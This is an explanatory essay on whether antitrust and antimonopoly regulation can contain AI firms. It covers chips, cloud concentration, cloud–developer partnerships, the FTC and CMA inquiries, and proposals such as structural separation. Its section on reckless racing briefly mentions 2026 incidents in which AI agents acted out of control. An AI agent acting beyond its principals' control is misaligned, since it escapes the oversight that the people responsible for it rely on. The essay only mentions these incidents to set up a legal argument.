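# Antitrust enforcers and antimonopoly scholars on whether competition law can contain AI firms

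## Competition law and the layers of the AI industry

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, prohibits monopolization, collusion between rivals and mergers that harm competition. Since 2023 competition agencies and legal scholars have asked whether it can contain the companies that build AI and their suppliers. The worry arises because five American firms own most of the world's AI computing power, and some of them also develop AI models and hold stakes in the independent developers that rent their machines.

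"Contain" has two meanings in this debate. The first is keeping markets open, so that a new company can buy chips, rent computing and reach customers without a dominant firm shutting it out. The second is preventing AI firms from gaining influence that the public cannot check. Either goal can be met without the other. Five developers might compete fiercely on price and quality while each makes decisions of great public importance that nobody outside the company can overrule. A single supplier under strict regulation would have no competitors but could still be held accountable to a good degree. American courts now read competition law mostly as a way to keep markets open, and much of the argument is over how far it can also check the firms' influence.

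### What US law forbids

Nearly all US competition law rests on three statutes: the Sherman Act (1890), the Clayton Act (1914), and the Federal Trade Commission Act (1914). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforce them. State governments and injured companies can also sue under the Sherman and Clayton Acts.

None of the three statutes forbids a company to be large. The FTC tells businesses in its guidance that a firm may hold a monopoly, charge high prices and compete aggressively, and that it breaks the law only if it gains or keeps a monopoly by unreasonable methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Monopoly and Monopolization* likewise states that US law has no "no fault" monopolization and that monopoly power alone violates none of the three acts. A complainant must also show harm to competition in the market as a whole, not just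 to one competitor. An AI developer that pulls far ahead because it built a better model therefore does not break antitrust law by doing so, however much power it ends up with.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolization. Under the Supreme Court's test, which the Department of Justice (DOJ) restated in a 2008 report it later withdrew, a plaintiff must still prove two things. The firm must have monopoly power in a "relevant market", meaning a set of products that customers treat as substitutes. It must also have acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through a superior product, business skill or luck. Courts have condemned fairly few practices under the second part of the test. The law review article *The Morality of Monopolization Law* lists below-cost pricing, exclusionary contracts and, in limited circumstances, refusals to deal with rivals.

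Exclusionary contracts are probably the easiest of these to picture. The FTC's *Competition Counts*, a brochure for the public, describes a drug company that signed exclusive deals with the suppliers of a key ingredient, so generic manufacturers could not get it. A $5 prescription would have cost $150. The FTC and 32 states challenged the contracts and won a $100 million settlement. If a Section 2 case succeeds, a judge can order the firm to stop the practice, deal with rivals on set terms or, at the extreme, sell off part of itself. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

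Merger law lets enforcers act earlier and requires them to prove less. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire another's shares or assets if the deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Enforcers can rely on a well-founded prediction of that effect without proving misconduct. The section covers minority stakes as well as whole companies, but exempts shares held purely as an investment. Companies must notify both agencies of large deals before closing them. If an agency objects, it can negotiate changes, such as the sale of an overlapping business, or ask a federal judge to block the deal. It can also sue to unwind a deal after it closes.

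Companies do not have to report many acquisitions to the antitrust agencies. In a 2021 study, the FTC counted 616 such deals by Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft over roughly a decade, most of them worth between $1 million and $25 million.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which deals with collusion, requires the plaintiff to prove that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. Judges condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between rivals, almost automatically because they do so much damage; for the rest, a court weighs harm against benefit. The archived FTC guide to the antitrust laws gives the example of two people forming a partnership, which restrains trade in a sense but may well be lawful. Courts can stop an illegal agreement and award triple damages, and in cartel cases the Justice Department can bring criminal charges that lead to fines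 or prison. A good motive does not exempt an agreement from Section 1, so rival AI developers that agreed to hold back a product would also have to consider whether their agreement was illegal.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress deliberately left open. It covers everything the Sherman Act covers and also some conduct that threatens competition without meeting the full test for monopolization or collusion, though how much is disputed. Only the FTC can enforce the section. It can hear a case before its own administrative judge and order the company to stop, subject to appeal in the federal courts, but it cannot fine a company for a first violation.

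### How the British authority differs

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces similar bans on collusion and on the abuse of a dominant position. It has more power over mergers than the FTC, which usually has to persuade a judge to block a deal. The CMA can prohibit a deal itself, though the companies can then appeal to a specialist tribunal. British merger law also covers deals in which one company gains only "material influence" over another's policy. This low threshold matters when a technology company buys a stake in an AI developer without taking it over.

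The larger difference dates from January 2025, when new powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 came into force. The CMA can now designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then write rules for it. The 

 conditions appear in the CMA's *How the UK’s digital markets competition regime works*. The company must have a UK turnover above £1 billion or a global turnover above £25 billion. It must have "substantial and entrenched" market power in the activity, which the CMA judges by looking five years ahead. And it must hold a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on the activity or because the company can extend its power into neighbouring ones.

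An investigation usually lasts nine months, and a designation holds for five years. Unlike liability under Section 2, designation does not mean the company did anything wrong. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are tailored rules aimed at fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It can also investigate a specific competition problem and order a remedy, such as making rival products work together. According to *New U.K. digital markets regime*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, these remedies can include structural separation (barring a company in one layer of an industry from owning a business in another), and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its global turnover. Designated companies must also report deals worth £25 million or more before completing them.

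In January 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under the regime, into Google's search business and Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. In applying the regime to AI, the CMA would have no trouble showing that Amazon, Microsoft or Google meets the size test. The five-year forecast looks harder, because the CMA would have to conclude that a firm's power will last in an industry where market shares have shifted a lot within a single year.

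### The AI stack

People in the industry speak of an AI "stack", in which each layer depends on the one beneath. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) divides the stack into chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications.

The bottom layer consists of specialized chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel to train and run AI models. Nvidia leads this layer, though its share depends on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity at over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put it at about three-fifths in November 2026. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), reported in August that Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI accelerators.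 Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management found that Nvidia accounts for only 39% of the computing that leading AI developers have contracted to buy, compared with 83% of AI chip revenue in 2023 to 2025, as reported in Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026).

Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which add to computing capacity but for years were not sold to outside buyers. In a monopolization case, the two sides would dispute whether the relevant market includes these chips. A judge who counted only chips sold to outside buyers would see a firm with overwhelming power, while one who included the cloud companies' own chips would see a strong leader with large rivals. The second view has gained ground because Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to others.

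Nvidia's position rests on software as well as hardware. Its programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer that switches chips may have to rework its software. Nvidia estimates that four million developers were using CUDA in May 2023. According to Huxiu, Nvidia's top chips sell for about $30,000 each at a profit margin of around 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. High margins attract competitors. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, and about 150 start-ups are designing AI chips, but Google and Amazon still spend most of their investment budgets on Nvidia products. Nvidia and AMD both rely on companies such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. to make the chips they design.

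Most AI developers don't own enough chips, so they rent them from cloud providers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures given in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The three firms' joint share barely changed from a year before, falling from 62% to 61%, but Google gained three points and Amazon lost three, so the leaders are taking customers from each other. Section 2 is of little use here, because US courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market, and three firms with a joint share of 61% are not a monopolist unless they collude.

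Those figures cover cloud services of every kind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures AI computing more closely by tracking who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter. The estimates draw on sales data, company accounts and analysts' work, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

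The third layer holds the data and the foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders. The cost of training is a barrier to entry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the figure to reach $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The amount of data needed is also a barrier. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which FTC staff equate to some 112 million novels. Companies that run large platforms can draw on what their users post.

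Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so that anyone can run the model. Open weights should loosen control of this layer, but so far they have only partly done so. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models accounted for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. The commentary attributes this to the cost of switching once a business has built its product around one supplier's model.

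The top layer is applications, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, and AI features in search engines and office software. This layer is the easiest to enter, but companies that already own a popular product can immediately put their own AI in front of its users.

### Supplier, investor and rival at once

The layers matter more because some companies operate in several of them. Google, for example, rents computing to Anthropic, which gets its capacity from Google and Amazon. Google had also invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by January 2025, according to public reports, and its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude for the same customers. Their arrangement is an AI partnership, a deal in which a cloud provider invests in a developer and supplies it with computing without acquiring the company. Microsoft has had a similar arrangement with OpenAI, and Amazon has one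 with Anthropic.

In such a deal, Google might gain as a rival by giving Anthropic worse terms or slower access to chips, but it would lose revenue as a supplier and damage its own investment as a shareholder. Anthropic can also turn to Amazon, which limits how badly Google could treat it. Whether the arrangement harms competition therefore depends on the contract terms and on how scarce computing is at the time, and outsiders have little information about either.

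Existing legal tools are a poor fit for this kind of deal. Merger control can reach a minority stake, but the government would have to predict a substantial loss of competition from a deal that also gives a challenger the funding and computing power to compete. A monopolization claim would require monopoly power, and Google's shares of cloud services and AI computing are well below that level. Section 1 of the Sherman Act could prohibit an unreasonable exclusivity clause. Section 5 of the FTC Act might cover more, if the courts accept a broader reading of it.

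### Enforcers and antimonopoly scholars

Two groups have tried to address the problem. The enforcers are chiefly the FTC under Lina Khan, who chaired it from 2021 to January 2025, and the CMA. Both opened inquiries into AI partnerships, believing that agencies should use their existing powers before a few firms gain lasting control. The other group includes the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt and Tejas Narechania of Berkeley, and the Open Markets Institute, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. They favour an antimonopoly approach, which combines competition law with utility-style regulation and public provision, including structural separation and publicly owned computing. The two approaches differ mainly in what triggers the law. US competition law requires an unreasonable act, an agreement or a harmful merger, whereas an antimonopoly rule can apply to a company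 because of its position, even if it won that position fairly.

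## Why enforcers want existing law used early

### The lesson from social media

Lina Khan's case for early enforcement starts with social media. In a *New York Times* essay of May 2023, while she chaired the FTC, Khan wrote that a revolutionary set of technologies had ended up "concentrating enormous private power over key services" and doing great harm to people's privacy and security. She thought officials had failed to intervene while they still could, and she did not want them to repeat the mistake with AI. *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, treats the essay as part of an attempt by the agency to insert itself into every part of the economy.

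Khan told a press event in April 2023 that a handful of firms held the "raw materials" of AI: data, cloud services and computing power (Fortune, 2023). In the essay, she added that these firms could refuse to supply a start-up that competed with them, or supply it on worse terms, and so decide which companies succeed in the markets that depend on them. In a talk that November, covered in *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI* from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), she named "excessive" prices and "coercive" demands on buyers as particular concerns. If she is right, the start-ups that might have competed could be gone by the time enforcers have clear proof of harm.

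Khan also gave examples of enforcement that worked, which Bove (2023) recounts in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*. IBM had about 70% of the computer market when the government sued it in 1969. Under that pressure, IBM began to sell its software separately from its hardware, a change Khan credits with trillions of dollars of growth. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company settled in 1982 by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. Bove cites research showing that telecommunications patenting rose 19% between 1981 and 1990, after being flat or falling for a decade.

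These examples support tough enforcement more than early enforcement. IBM and AT&T were already entrenched when the government sued them, and the IBM case ran for 13 years before the government dropped it without a verdict. Critics often complain about this slowness. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler argue that after-the-fact antitrust cannot keep pace with technology markets.

Acting early is also difficult, because the agency must persuade a judge with a forecast. The FTC faced this problem when it sued in 2022 to stop Meta from buying a virtual-reality start-up. A federal judge let the deal go ahead in early 2023 because the agency had not shown that Meta would probably have entered the market on its own.

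### What the FTC learned from five companies

An agency that wants to act early must first find out what companies are doing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to hand over documents and answer questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the commission used this power on Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for their partnership agreements, the reasons for them, the companies' influence over each other's decisions, and their internal analyses of the effect on competition. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and the FTC published a staff report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

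The study covered three partnerships. FTC staff compiled these sums from public reports:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The figure for Anthropic's commitment to Amazon excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion. By these figures, Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it.

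Staff identified five key terms in the confidential documents, though not every partnership contained all of them. The first gave the cloud providers equity and a share of revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft could take up to $92 billion in profit from OpenAI, according to press reports. Some of the companies had also considered whether the cloud provider might one day buy the developer outright.

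The providers also gained rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, to varying degrees. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before putting it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. Such terms stop a developer from using its best product to win customers away from its investor.

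The third term was a commitment to spend money on the investor's cloud, which is explained below. The fourth was an exchange of resources and information. Developers got discounted computing and technical support, and cloud providers got access to models, training methods, engineers and sales figures. One provider tracked its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. Finally, under the deals, cloud providers put the developers' models into their own products, and developers reached the providers' business customers.

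Some of the companies said openly why they wanted all this. One cloud provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another document described the relationship as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which is useful to a company deciding where to build data centres. A provider also noted that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had similarly said in public that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing and data to carry on alone.

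These documents are good evidence of what some companies wanted, but weaker evidence of how common the practices were. Staff anonymized them to protect trade secrets and often wrote only that "at least one" company or partnership did something, so readers cannot tell whether a clause appears in one deal or in all three.

### How circular spending works

Staff used the term "circular spending" for investment money that the developer must spend on the investor's own cloud services. A hypothetical example shows why an investor might like this arrangement. Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a developer, and the contract requires the developer to spend $800 million of it on the provider's cloud. Delivering that service costs the provider $500 million in servers, power and labor.

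The provider pays $1 billion, gets $800 million back in cloud sales and spends $500 million to provide the service. It therefore spends a net $700 million on shares that would cost anyone else $1 billion. If the developer fails, the provider loses at most $700 million, and it can rent the servers to somebody else. It has also booked $800 million in revenue that no rival cloud had a chance to compete for.

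A pension fund that invested the same $1 billion would get none of these advantages. It would probably have to demand a larger stake or a lower price, so cloud providers can outbid ordinary investors for the most promising developers. The arrangement could still be good for the developer, which needs computing anyway and might not find the money elsewhere. Whether competition suffers depends largely on how much of the developer's total computing demand the commitment covers and for how long. Anthropic's 2023 contract with Amazon, for instance, reportedly called for $4 billion over five years.

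FTC staff found that several companies appeared to view their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One provider put the large cloud commitment first in a list of reasons for the deal. Another reasoned that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. At least one company said publicly that its investment and cloud contract were separate because different teams had negotiated them, but the documents make that hard to accept as a general account.

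### Three things to watch

After describing the contracts, staff used the report's last substantive section to consider how these might affect competition, and picked out three "areas to watch".

The first concern was access to inputs, meaning computing and skilled engineers. A provider that owns part of one developer has a reason to favour it over others when computing is short. Computing was short in 2023, when developers reported waiting months for servers. One provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed bursts of capacity but could not sign long contracts. Another document, which FTC staff quoted again in a post announcing the report, included a complaint that steep discounts for a few large customers were "driving hoarding behavior". None of this shows that a provider deliberately withheld computing from a rival, because a shortage in which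 the biggest customers were served first would have produced much the same documents.

Staff's second concern was the difficulty of switching cloud providers. Contracts can tie a developer to one cloud, and so can software written for one company's chips. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later. A model can be out of date within a year, so a migration that long could leave a developer behind its competitors.

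The remaining concern was access to sensitive information. A cloud provider that hosts other companies' models can see which ones customers use and how much, including models from developers in which it has no stake. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue by May 2024. A provider could use this data to decide which models to build itself. Staff had documents in which at least one provider compared usage of its own models with usage of others' and based business decisions on the comparison. Staff did not establish that this harmed any developer.

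Staff wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and did not use the word "market" in its antitrust sense. To judge the effect on competition, they would have needed evidence from companies outside the study, such as the start-ups that could not get computing power.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became FTC chair three days later, thought staff should have only described the contracts. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), he approved publication because Congress and the public deserved to understand the deals. But he dissented from the section on areas to watch, which he called speculation, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions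 about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves.

Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, joined that dissent. But she wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that the study left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI. She wanted later work to examine whether contracts between such companies restricted what users could say.

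Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence, which staff had conceded. But his objection is harder to reconcile with his own view of the danger. He wrote that AI might be the most significant challenge to the big technology firms since they became dominant, and that the FTC must make sure those firms do not control AI innovators to blunt that challenge. The agency cannot guard against that without some view of what today's contracts may lead to. Both camps wanted vigilance but disagreed about how much the agency should say before it had a case.

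### The CMA's two reviews

The CMA began its own review of foundation models in May 2023, the day after Khan's essay appeared. It drew on published research, requests for information, and discussions with developers, businesses and academics. The CMA examined whether new developers could enter the market, how the models might change competition in other markets, and whether consumers had enough protection. Like the FTC in its study, the CMA did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

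In its first report, in September 2023, the CMA set out how the market could develop well or badly, depending on questions nobody could yet answer, such as whether developers would need ever-larger models or data that only a few firms own. If small or open models proved good enough for most uses, many companies could compete. If not, the owners of computing power and data would have a lasting advantage.

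The CMA proposed seven principles to steer towards the better outcome. Developers should have access to key inputs without undue restrictions, and both open and closed business models should survive. Businesses should have a real choice of how to use models and be able to switch between them. The other principles were fair dealing (for instance, no bundling that shuts out rivals), transparency about a model's limits, and accountability to consumers. The principles had no legal force, but they foreshadowed the kind of rules the CMA can now write for firms with strategic market status.

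By its April 2024 update, the CMA was much more worried. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, said it had started out curious and now had real concerns. The update described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA warned that firms controlling computing, data or expertise might restrict access to protect themselves, that companies with popular products might use them to steer customers towards their own AI, and that partnerships between leading players might extend the power they already had.

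Events between the two reports help explain the change. Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic a week after the first report, Google committed up to $2 billion to Anthropic in October, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the developer Inflection to run its consumer AI business. The CMA was reacting to deals as well as forecasts. Still, the figure of 90 is weak evidence of control by itself, because it combines small stakes, distribution agreements and multibillion-dollar alliances. Some of those deals probably gave a young company the means to challenge an incumbent. The CMA still had to examine them one at a time under merger law.

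In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the FTC and the US Justice Department issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They shared the CMA's concerns about inputs, existing market power and partnerships, and endorsed fair dealing, interoperability (products that work together) and choice. The statement created no new powers, and each authority still applied its own law and made its own decisions. It was probably most useful as a warning to companies that four enforcers were examining the same deals and asking the same questions.

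### Reckless racing as unfair competition

In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had acted out of control, Khan, who had by then left the FTC, made a new argument for using existing law. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, reports a post in which she argued that the ban on unfair methods of competition could apply to developers that behave dangerously while knowing that this may compel rivals to follow. In 2023 she had worried that AI would have too little competition, but this argument concerns harm caused by competition itself. The law would hold firms accountable for how they compete, and the FTC would not need to prove that any of them had a monopoly.

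Khan relied on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision about penny sweets. Keppel sold packs in which chance decided what a child got. One pack held 120 pieces at a cent each, and four wrappers hid a one-cent coin, so the children who picked those got the sweet for free. Children preferred these packs to ordinary ones, even though the sweets were often smaller or worse. Some manufacturers refused to copy the scheme because they thought it wrong to teach children to gamble, and they lost sales. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order.

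Keppel had no monopoly, had not colluded with anyone, and left its competitors free to sell the same kind of pack. The Court held that this freedom was no defence. It was unfair to make rivals lose business unless they would "descend to a practice" that they felt a powerful moral compulsion to avoid, even if the practice was not a crime. An AI developer that cuts its safety testing to release sooner puts similar pressure on a more careful developer, which must do the same or lose customers.

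The parallel is weakest on what would be forbidden. Anyone could identify a pack with a coin in it, and public policy against gambling was well established, but there is no comparable agreement on how much testing an AI model needs before release. The Court in *Keppel* also cautioned that the FTC Act does not authorize the agency merely to censor the morals of businessmen, so the FTC would have to tie the danger to a particular practice and to its effect on rivals.

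Later decisions partly support Khan. In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), the Supreme Court relied on *Keppel* in holding that the FTC may consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it repeated that unfair methods include practices that offend public policy for reasons other than violating the antitrust laws. But the dentists had agreed among themselves to withhold X-rays from insurers, so the FTC could win that case on ordinary antitrust grounds.

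Appeal courts have been less willing to side with the FTC where a company acted alone. In *Official Airline Guides v. FTC* (1980), a federal appeal court refused to let the agency control how a monopoly publisher listed airlines' flights, because the publisher did not compete with the airlines. In *Ethyl* (1984), the same court overturned an FTC order against makers of petrol additives. It held that, without collusion, the agency must show at least an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. An AI developer would argue that it released its model early because customers wanted it, and many judges would accept that reason as legitimate.

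The FTC under Khan tried to revive the broader reading in a November 2022 policy statement, but such statements do not bind the courts. The agency has settled most of its cases of this kind since the 1980s, so the appeal decisions still largely stand. Judges also owe the agency less deference than they once did. In *Keppel*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the FTC's view of what was unfair, but in 2024 it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

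*Keppel* remains good law, but a general charge of "racing" would very likely fail. A narrower case might have a chance, for example against a developer that dropped a safety test it had called essential, knowing that rivals would have to drop theirs. The FTC would need internal documents to show the motive, and evidence that a competitor had lost business or cut its testing in response. It could get both with the powers it used in the 6(b) study. Even if the FTC won, an order would bind only the company it named, and the appeal could outlast several generations of models.

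Khan wants new legislation as well as enforcement of existing law. In an October interview, reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she repeated the comparison with social media and called on Congress to legislate for AI as it had for railways, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

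## Why antimonopoly scholars want more than antitrust

Three years before Khan's interview, two law professors argued in a draft of *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the technology itself pushes the AI industry towards monopoly or oligopoly (control by a few firms), and that lawsuits against individual companies will come too late to prevent this (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2023). They wanted government to set rules for the industry in advance, as it once did for railways and telephone networks. The version published in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* kept the argument but stated several claims more cautiously (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024).

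### Why a few firms come to dominate

The argument begins with fixed costs. A developer must pay for chips, data and engineers before its model earns anything. Meta used about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train a model it released in 2023. Answering one more question costs very little by comparison, so a developer with many customers can charge each of them less than a small rival could. Some models also improve by learning from users' queries, which attracts more users and more queries, and a latecomer may never catch up. In earlier work, Narechania argued that machine learning resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

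Scarce inputs add to the problem. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print the smallest chips, and it charges up to $200 million for each. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, reportedly put Apple ahead of other customers during a shortage. Cloud customers who want to leave their provider must retrain staff, rewrite software and often pay "egress fees" to take their data with them. Some businesses said even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch.

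Training data is also getting harder to obtain, as websites such as Reddit have begun to charge for data they once gave away. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore expect only one or a few foundation models to survive in many fields. They see many companies making applications, but nearly all of those companies depend on the concentrated layers below.

Their forecast for chips has held up well. In 2023 they saw the large cloud companies designing chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, and warned that a handful of integrated giants might replace a single dominant supplier. Google and Amazon now sell their chips to others. The forecast for models is too loose to test, because "one or a few" covers both a monopoly and the present contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those are very different markets for customers. Between the draft and the published version, they also changed the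 abstract's description of parts of the supply chain from "already monopolistic or oligopolistic" to "highly concentrated", but kept the stronger words in the introduction.

The published version also adds a section on open models, which other scholars had presented as a cure for concentration. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that an open model still needs chips and a cloud to run on, and that its owner can attach conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required its permission for any application with more than 700 million users. A large company can also use openness to extend its position, as Google did by giving away the Android operating system.

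### The harms they expect

Antimonopoly scholars worry that innovation will suffer, mainly because a cloud provider or model developer may copy its customers' products or favour its own. Several software companies have complained that Amazon's cloud business did this. If investors expect it, they may refuse to fund start-ups in what venture capitalists call the "kill zone" around a dominant firm. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an economic model of this effect, but the model shows only that it can happen. AI start-ups have still raised enormous sums, although much of Anthropic's money came from cloud providers.

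Users could face high prices and poor quality. Amazon's cloud business earned margins of around 30%, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that 50 large software companies could raise their combined market value by about $100 billion by running their own infrastructure. If only one or two models exist for a task, every application built on them inherits their flaws. The authors think competition might also produce less biased or more private products, but they don't promise it.

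Their security argument has better support. A war over Taiwan could cut off advanced chips, and the US Treasury warned in 2023 that an incident at one cloud provider could affect many financial companies at once. But more competitors would not automatically reduce these risks, since five rival chip designers that all relied on TSMC would be just as exposed as one.

### Why they think lawsuits are not enough

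Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a big antitrust case can deter other companies as well as the defendant. But they doubt that many AI cases would succeed, because the Supreme Court has narrowed the claims that plaintiffs would need most.

If a cloud provider sells computing below cost until a smaller competitor fails, a plaintiff must show under *Brooke Group* (1993) that the provider would probably recover its losses later through higher prices. A provider could also charge a developer so much for computing that the developer cannot match the price of the provider's own model. AT&T's competitors made a similar complaint that it charged them a high wholesale price for broadband while selling cheaply to households. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale.

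A developer might instead call the cloud an "essential facility". Under this doctrine, a monopolist must share something that competitors need and cannot realistically duplicate, if sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine, and in *Trinko* (2004) it warned that forced sharing could discourage investment. A developer that can choose between Amazon, Microsoft and Google would also struggle to show that any of them is a monopolist.

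Even a successful case can take years and deals with only one company's conduct. Private plaintiffs may not want to sue a firm that supplies their chips or hosts their product. Judges seldom know much about the technology, whereas a specialist agency could collect information from the whole industry and revise its rules. The draft concluded that rules set in advance would be "superior tools". The published version calls them "essential tools and important complements" to antitrust, but its abstract still predicts they will probably work better than enforcement after the fact.

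### Tools from railways, telephones and banks

Structural separation has a precedent in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they held a stake. A railway that owned a coal mine could no longer favour its own coal over a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the idea mainly to the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could rent out computing but could not own models or applications that compete with their customers' products. They like the rule partly because it is easy to enforce, since a regulator has to check what a company owns rather than monitor its daily behaviour.

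Under a non-discrimination duty, a cloud provider could keep those businesses but would have to serve every customer, including its rivals, on equal terms. Regulated carriers traditionally published a list of prices, called a tariff, and charged everyone those prices. The draft said cloud providers "should" do the same, and the published article says they "could". Sitaraman and Narechania's policy brief based on the research, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, says the law should require it. The duty could also apply to chipmakers during a shortage, or to developers that sell access to their models.

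Interoperability rules would make it easier to change suppliers. When regulators required telephone companies to let customers keep their numbers, switching became much easier. A common technical interface for AI could let a developer train a model on one cloud and run it on another, or replace an OpenAI model with a Google one without rebuilding its application. Antimonopoly scholars also suggest making competitors use federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. That would spread the benefits of data, but it could also leave the companies sharing one model, which would conflict with the policy's aim of increasing competition.

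The draft and the policy brief also include licensing. Cloud providers might have to "know their customers", as banks do, and the government might license certain models for safety. The published article omits this section. Licensing addresses danger more directly than the other tools, but it can keep newcomers out.

A public option is a service that the government provides alongside private ones, like the postal service's parcel delivery. A public cloud would give researchers and start-ups an alternative to private providers and make it harder for those providers to overcharge. Japan was building a supercomputer for this purpose in 2023. In the United States, the National Science Foundation proposed a National AI Research Resource, but Narechania and Sitaraman warn that it could end up buying computing from the companies it was supposed to help users avoid. They expect a public cloud to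 increase competition only "marginally", which seems right given how much the private firms spend.

They also suggest cooperatives owned by their users. Early American legislatures gave customers voting power in some turnpike, canal and bank companies to limit monopoly pricing. Universities, charities and government could similarly own a research cloud together. Congress had already committed $52.7 billion to chips in 2022, and the authors ask officials to consider whether subsidies will help new chip producers or entrench old ones.

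### One cloud provider under two rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A cloud provider has its own AI model and rents chips to a start-up with a competing model. Running a chip costs the provider $2 an hour, and it charges outsiders $3. Training each model takes 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours, so the start-up pays $72 million while the provider spends $48 million. In a shortage, the provider can also give its own team chips first.

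Under a non-discrimination duty, the provider publishes a price of $3 and charges its model division the same. The division now also records a cost of $72 million, but the company as a whole still spends only $48 million, because the other $24 million is a transfer between its divisions. If the provider raised the price to $4 for everybody, the start-up would pay another $24 million, while the company's actual spending on its own model would not change. The provider might lose other customers, however. This is why Narechania and Sitaraman say that regulators sometimes need to set the price as well.

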